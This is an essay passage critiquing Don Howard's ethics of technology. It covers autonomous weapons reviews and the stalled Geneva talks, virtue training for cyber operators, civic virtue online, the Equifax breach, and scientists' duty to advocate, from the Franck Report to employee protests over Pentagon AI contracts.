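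Howard is wrong about which states Article 36 binds. He writes that 174 states have ratified the protocol, including all NATO members and "every other major nation" apart from Pakistan, Iran and the United States. But Turkey, a NATO member, has not ratified it, and neither have India and Israel. This matters because Turkey and Israel are leading makers of armed drones. As Howard says, the United States reviews new weapons under its own rules. Other states outside the protocol could do the same, but the treaty does not require them to.

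The proposal is also hard to apply to the learning machines that Howard hopes will supplement Arkin's rules. A certificate covers the weapon as it was when tested. If the weapon keeps learning in the field, it may behave differently a month later, and reviewers would have to decide how much change makes it a new weapon. Freezing its software before the test would solve this, but it would also prevent the continued moral growth that Howard admires in people.

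### Respect and the soldier's own virtue

Better performance would not satisfy every critic. The philosopher Robert Sparrow grants in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than its critics usually admit. He still objects to it because such weapons fail to express respect for the enemy as a human being. A 2016 reply, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, disputes that this separates them from weapons that armies already accept. Howard's remarks about drone operators support this reply, since an artillery officer may never see the people the shells hit. Sparrow's objection would then also apply to much of modern war, and some people would accept that conclusion.

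Scholars had a similar argument in 2025. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends a comparison much like Howard's but places the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. He expects machines to outperform soldiers fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), reply that Heller misrepresents the moral case against these weapons. They argue that some critics call the weapons wrong in themselves, and that Heller answers as if these critics had claimed that humans are good in themselves.

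Heller calls his argument consequentialist. Howard also argues from consequences when he counts wrongful deaths, which is surprising in someone who recommends virtue ethics for machines. He could reply that a humane commander would want fewer civilians to die, but a virtue ethicist should also ask how relying on these machines affects the commander's character. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, raises the worry that autonomous systems will cause "moral deskilling" in the armed forces. If people acquire good judgment by practice, as Howard believes, then officers who leave the hardest decisions to machines will get less practice and be less able to tell when a machine has made a bad decision. Howard recognizes that machines could also spare soldiers the moral damage of killing, but his proposal has no test for either this benefit or the loss of skill.

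### The talks in Geneva

Howard traces the campaign for a ban to 2012, when Human Rights Watch called for one. Informal talks began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a formal group of experts took over in 2017. He says the campaigners retreated, first to a ban on offensive weapons and then to "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep real control over each use of force. He finds that idea as muddled as the arguments for a ban. It is vague, but his Brimstone example suggests one way to make it precise, because an operator who limits the area and the type of target keeps a good deal of control.

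Howard predicted that the major powers would never accept a ban, and so far he has been right. A week of talks ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Next Web's *UN talks fail to agree rules for ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding agreement.

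Howard's explanation for the deadlock is less convincing. In the summary of a webinar in Dakota Digital Academy's *Dakota digital discussions* (2023), he blames "strident insistence on a ban" for the lack of agreed norms. Yet the text under discussion in 2026 was much milder than a total ban. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty made concessions through the final night of talks. Løvold works for an organization that campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is still useful evidence. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to negotiate an instrument that might or might not be binding. Russia reportedly objected even to the word "negotiate", which was removed by half past three.

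Howard wants experts under this same convention to write the specifications for discrimination and proportionality. Because the convention works by consensus, Russia or the United States could block those specifications too. A group of willing states could adopt common tests on their own, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would then be the least likely to take part.

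## What does Howard think scientists and engineers owe society?

Howard does not expect treaties or programmed rules to settle every hard case, so a lot depends on the character of the people who build, operate and use new technology. He thinks scientists and engineers owe society more than competent work that does no harm. When they understand a grave danger better than the public does, they should say what should be done about it.

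### Communities of practice

Following MacIntyre, Howard thinks that people learn virtues from the communities of practice they belong to. These are groups whose members share an activity and standards for doing it well, such as a profession or the users of a social network. Newcomers copy the members they respect, and the group's approval sustains their habits. Standards differ between groups. For instance, Facebook users accept more personal disclosure than LinkedIn users.

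Howard's best example is his own hobby, genealogy. People who researched their families online used to share files containing the birth dates of living relatives and the Social Security numbers of the recently dead. When they realized that identity thieves were harvesting these details, careful members left them out, others followed, and the careful ones stopped sharing with anyone who still included them. Howard later found hundreds of such Social Security numbers in old files on his office computer. He says the practice changed without any new law, but a 2013 act of Congress did restrict access to federal records of anyone who had died in the previous three years.

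Howard answers the charge that virtue ethics cannot criticize another group's customs by pointing out that most people belong to several communities at once. As a contented customer of United Airlines, he can tell Verizon to improve its online service. As a member of the worldwide internet community, he can object when China snoops on travelers. This explains how people can criticize other groups but not how to decide who is right, because a Chinese official belongs to the same worldwide community and may think that surveillance serves it. It also gives no guidance to an engineer whose employer expects secrecy and whose profession expects a public warning. Howard wants her to consider the good of both the smaller and the larger community, but he has no method for ranking them.

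### Ten seconds inside a bank

"Virtue in Cyberconflict," Howard's chapter in Floridi and Taddeo's *The Ethics of Information Warfare* (2014), is about soldiers who attack and defend computer networks. It begins with Matteo Martemucci, who had commanded the US Air Force's network attack squadron, telling a 2012 conference that the military has to rely heavily on the operator's "integrity" because the law on such operations is patchy and decisions are made quickly. Howard argues that this reliance can be a good thing if the military trains people for it.

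A soldier who follows rules must first decide whether a rule covers the action. For example, the law of war forbids perfidy, but a soldier may need a military lawyer to say whether that includes a Trojan horse, a program disguised as something harmless. By the time the lawyer has answered, the opportunity may have passed. Better laws would not solve this, because networks would still be fast and complex. A virtuous operator recognizes what kind of situation it is and acts, much as a concert pianist plays without counting beats. The operator needs courage and honor, as well as what Aristotle called intellectual virtues, including practical wisdom, scientific knowledge and technical skill.

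Howard would teach these virtues through drill, practice and example. Operators would rehearse moral dilemmas in simulators, as pilots rehearse engine failures, and novices would work beside veterans. Redgwell (2023), in *Virtuous Leadership in Combat*, reports evidence that military training and experience strengthen moral agency, though the Army's survey of American troops in Iraq suggests they do not always strengthen it enough.

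Howard imagines an operator with access to a Gulf bank's server who can cripple a terrorist organization with one keystroke. With ten seconds left, she notices that a dozen American corporations have hidden money among the same accounts and would lose billions. Howard asks what justice, prudence and courage require, but he never says what she should do. He wants to show that she needs practice. But a simulator has to score her choice, so her instructors must decide which choice was right, just as someone had to label the lifeboat cases. They could then also turn their answer into a rule, such as "stop if you find unexpected civilian assets." A simple rule like this is as quick to apply as a habit, so the need for speed is a stronger argument against long deliberation than against rules.

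Some scholars think military ethics should shift from virtues to rules when technology spares one side nearly all the risk, a view Rebera and Wood describe in a 2025 article. Howard accepts that courage matters less for someone fighting remotely from a screen, which is partly why he gives the intellectual virtues so much weight.

### Civic virtue online

In a 2017 essay, Howard extends the argument to everyone who uses the internet. People usually discuss privacy and internet access as rights, but a civil right needs an authority to grant and enforce it. Estonia declared internet access a right in 2000, and Howard asks what happens to that right at the Latvian border. He also complains that rights define what people may do without encouraging them to do good.

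Howard would ask instead what people need to participate fully in a community. Nobody can join an online community without a connection, so telecom officials should help people get one, as election officials should help people vote. He adds peaceableness and comity, a courteous regard for other communities, to Walzer's list of civic virtues. Ordinary users, officials and companies should all have these virtues. Law's main role is to mark the point at which a community starts to exclude someone. Before that point, Howard would rather people set a good example or publish shared norms, as professional associations do in their codes of ethics. He and the roboticist Laurel Riek proposed such a code in 2014 for people who work on human-robot interaction.

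If a user ignores security updates and criminals take over her laptop to attack banks, Howard would let her provider cut off her internet access, even if the infection was not her fault, because other people need to reach their money. That seems reasonable, but she would also want a warning and a way to appeal if the provider has picked the wrong laptop, and rights are good at securing these protections. Howard replies that people who fear a tyrannical majority treat the community's good as a mere sum of individual goods, when most individual goods come from taking part in the community. This reply would not help a user whose provider had cut her off by mistake.

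### The flaw that Equifax left open

A company that leaves a known flaw unpatched is a harder case. In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a popular tool for building websites, released a fix for a serious flaw. The American credit bureau Equifax emailed a warning about the flaw to more than 400 employees, and its policy gave them 48 hours to install such fixes, but they missed one system. Attackers got in through it that May and stole data on about 147 million people.

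Nobody at Equifax intended the breach, but Miller, in *Cybersecurity, Ethics and Collective Responsibility*, counts culpable negligence as a security issue even without intent to harm. Howard's approach partly explains the breach, since Equifax had the right rule but was not in the habit of following it. Its former chief executive told Congress that one employee had failed to pass on the warning, but in a company with good habits, somebody else would have checked.

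The genealogists' remedy, to stop sharing with careless members, would not have worked on Equifax, because most of the people whose data it lost had never chosen to deal with it and could not leave. Howard says he accepts that his credit union holds his personal data because he joined it, but lenders send data to a credit bureau whether or not the borrower likes the bureau. Howard thought Congress was unlikely to legislate on corporate cybersecurity and put more hope in norms that governments and industry would develop together. Equifax had adopted a good norm but needed someone outside the company to enforce it, and it took regulators to make Equifax pay, in a settlement of up to $700 million.

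### What is wrong with technology ethics

Professional ethicists might help companies form better habits, but Howard thinks they have often gone about it badly. In the handbook chapter *Whence and W(h)ither Technology Ethics* (2021, in print 2022), he asks why technology ethics came to concentrate on risk and harm, and points to its roots in continental European philosophy, the environmental crisis and the Vietnam War. He also discusses the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's critique of technology, which Notre Dame's summary of the chapter describes as "ideology-laden."

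In AI and Faith's *The Good News about Technology Ethics*, Howard recalls giving a job talk in the 1970s on the ethics of nuclear power to philosophers who could not see why it was philosophy. Executives thought of ethics as a list of things they couldn't do. Now that both groups are interested in technology ethics, he wants engineers and managers to deal with ethical questions in their daily work, as part of the business plan, rather than have "carping philosophers" scold companies from outside or consultants fly in from time to time.

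This is demanding for the ethicists too, because they have to understand the technology. In *On the Pseudoproblem of Interdisciplinarity*, Howard says that hard work overcomes most barriers between disciplines and calls many of those who complain about them "lazy dilettantes." He also criticizes his own field, the philosophy of science, where philosophers long avoided public questions, arguing that science must be free of values to be objective. Howard thinks they adopted this view partly to protect themselves, first from Hitler and later from Joseph McCarthy. He concludes that scholars can take up moral and political questions without giving up objectivity.

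Howard also welcomes a leading technology firm's plan to give money to Notre Dame's new ethics center. He does not discuss the risk that ethicists will go easy on a donor. Outside critics may be irritating and ill informed, but they are more independent because the company cannot fire them.

In another blog post, Howard criticizes risk analysis, which policymakers use to pick the option with the best expected outcome. He raises the familiar objection that it is hard to trace all the consequences, and adds that there is no common measure of suffering and that the probability of a rare disaster is a guess. If we imagine a terrible enough catastrophe, it will outweigh everything else and rule out any innovation. He prefers prudence, honesty and perseverance.

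This doesn't undermine his argument for driverless cars, because he accepts estimates based on plenty of data, such as accident rates. But he goes too far when he says that cost-benefit arguments about rare events are "always bad arguments." A prudent scientist deciding whether to make a virus more dangerous in the laboratory must still weigh a small chance of a pandemic against what she might learn from the experiment. If she writes down her guesses, others can at least challenge them.

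### Franck and Oppenheimer

In 2014 the American Association for the Advancement of Science launched a website on climate change. The site said that scientists should make sure people understand the facts, but that it was not their role to tell people what to do. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Has a Duty to Advocate and Act*, Howard (2014) called this "an evasion of responsibility."

Howard's model is the Franck Report of 1945, in which James Franck and other scientists on the atomic bomb project in Chicago tried to dissuade the American government from using the bomb in a surprise attack on a civilian target. They wrote that they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware" and therefore had a duty to urge action. Howard contrasts them with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said that being scientists did not especially qualify them to decide how to use the bombs. The contrast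 is less neat than Howard makes it, because Oppenheimer also gave political advice. In June 1945 he and three colleagues told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

Howard compares experts to an off-duty paramedic, whom we expect to help a stranger having a heart attack because she knows how. Elsewhere he argues that scientific progress turns natural evils into moral ones. Nobody could have prevented the earthquake that caused the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, but a warning system would have saved tens of thousands of people, so Howard blames those deaths on us. This implies that experts can do wrong by failing to use what they know.

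Howard thinks professional associations share the duty. After gunmen killed an Iranian cyberwarfare commander in 2013, following several attacks on Iranian nuclear scientists, he called on engineers' and physicists' societies to protest because he feared that silence would make such killings an accepted practice. He later used the phrase "The Obligation to Act" as the title of an article in *American Scientist*. His publication list on the website of SRPoiSE, a consortium for socially relevant philosophy of science and engineering, dates the article to 2021 but gives the volume as 100, which is the 2012 volume. The year is probably right, because the list is chronological.

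The paramedic comparison has a weakness, because a paramedic knows the treatment as well as the diagnosis, whereas a climate scientist can be an authority on warming and know little about taxes or power grids. The Franck Report itself disclaimed any authority on national policy. Howard allows that scientists should keep research and advocacy apart except in extraordinary circumstances. Even then, advocates will disagree, and although expertise may oblige them to speak, the public still has to decide between them. One of Howard's examples of a scientist who spoke out is the climate researcher James Hansen, whom police arrested at protests against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Howard himself argued in 2014 that environmentalists should support the pipeline, because moving oil by rail is more dangerous.

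### The Pentagon contracts

Technology workers were then starting to act on a similar sense of duty. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In February 2019, Microsoft employees demanded that their company cancel an Army contract for augmented-reality headsets. Microsoft's chief executive replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies. Howard discussed such protests in *From Einstein’s Philosophy to the Ethics of High Technology*, an Athenaeum Review podcast recorded on March 7, 2019.

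The principles in Howard's essays give him reason to respect the protesters, though not necessarily to agree with them. They knew what the technology could do, and they spoke up as Franck had. Walzer counts participation as a civic virtue. But he also counts loyalty to republican government, and Microsoft's reply appealed to something close to that. Howard also believes that well-designed military AI could save civilians. An engineer who agreed with him might do more good by staying on the project and insisting on safeguards, if managers would listen to her.

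### Can good character bear the weight?

Critics often say that virtue ethics gives poor guidance, because "do what an honest person would do" is little help to someone who is unsure what honesty requires. Howard answers that a person of good character compares the new situation with "relevantly similar" ones and acts as she did then. Yet in his attack on risk analysis, he dismisses reasoning by analogy by asking who can define "relevantly similar." The same objection applies equally to the operator in the bank's server, who has never seen anything like the accounts in front of her.

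Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that people have stable characters. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students across a campus to give a talk, some of them on the parable of the Good Samaritan, and placed a slumped, coughing man in their path. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. This result challenges a theory that relies on character when people have only ten seconds to decide. Howard can reply that virtues are tendencies that sometimes fail, and that practicing under time pressure might make them more reliable. He also thinks that good conduct depends as much on the surrounding community as on anything inside the person, which would mean that an employer who wants honest engineers should first examine the deadlines it sets.

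Company incentives are a further difficulty, which MacIntyre recognized. He distinguished the goods internal to a practice, such as a well-made bridge, from external goods such as money and status, and warned that institutions tend to corrupt practices by pursuing external goods. In 2018 Howard proposed "Socratism," the habit of questioning a community's aims and practices, as a civic virtue to resist this corruption. Vallor welcomed the idea but wondered whether an organization can have a character distinct from the characters of its staff.

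Asking questions can be dangerous, as it was for Socrates, who was put to death for his, and engineers who fear losing their income may prefer to keep quiet. Howard's paper cites American whistleblower law and the State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets diplomats object to policy and forbids reprisals against them. When about a thousand officials signed a dissent memo in 2017 against President Trump's travel ban, the White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go."
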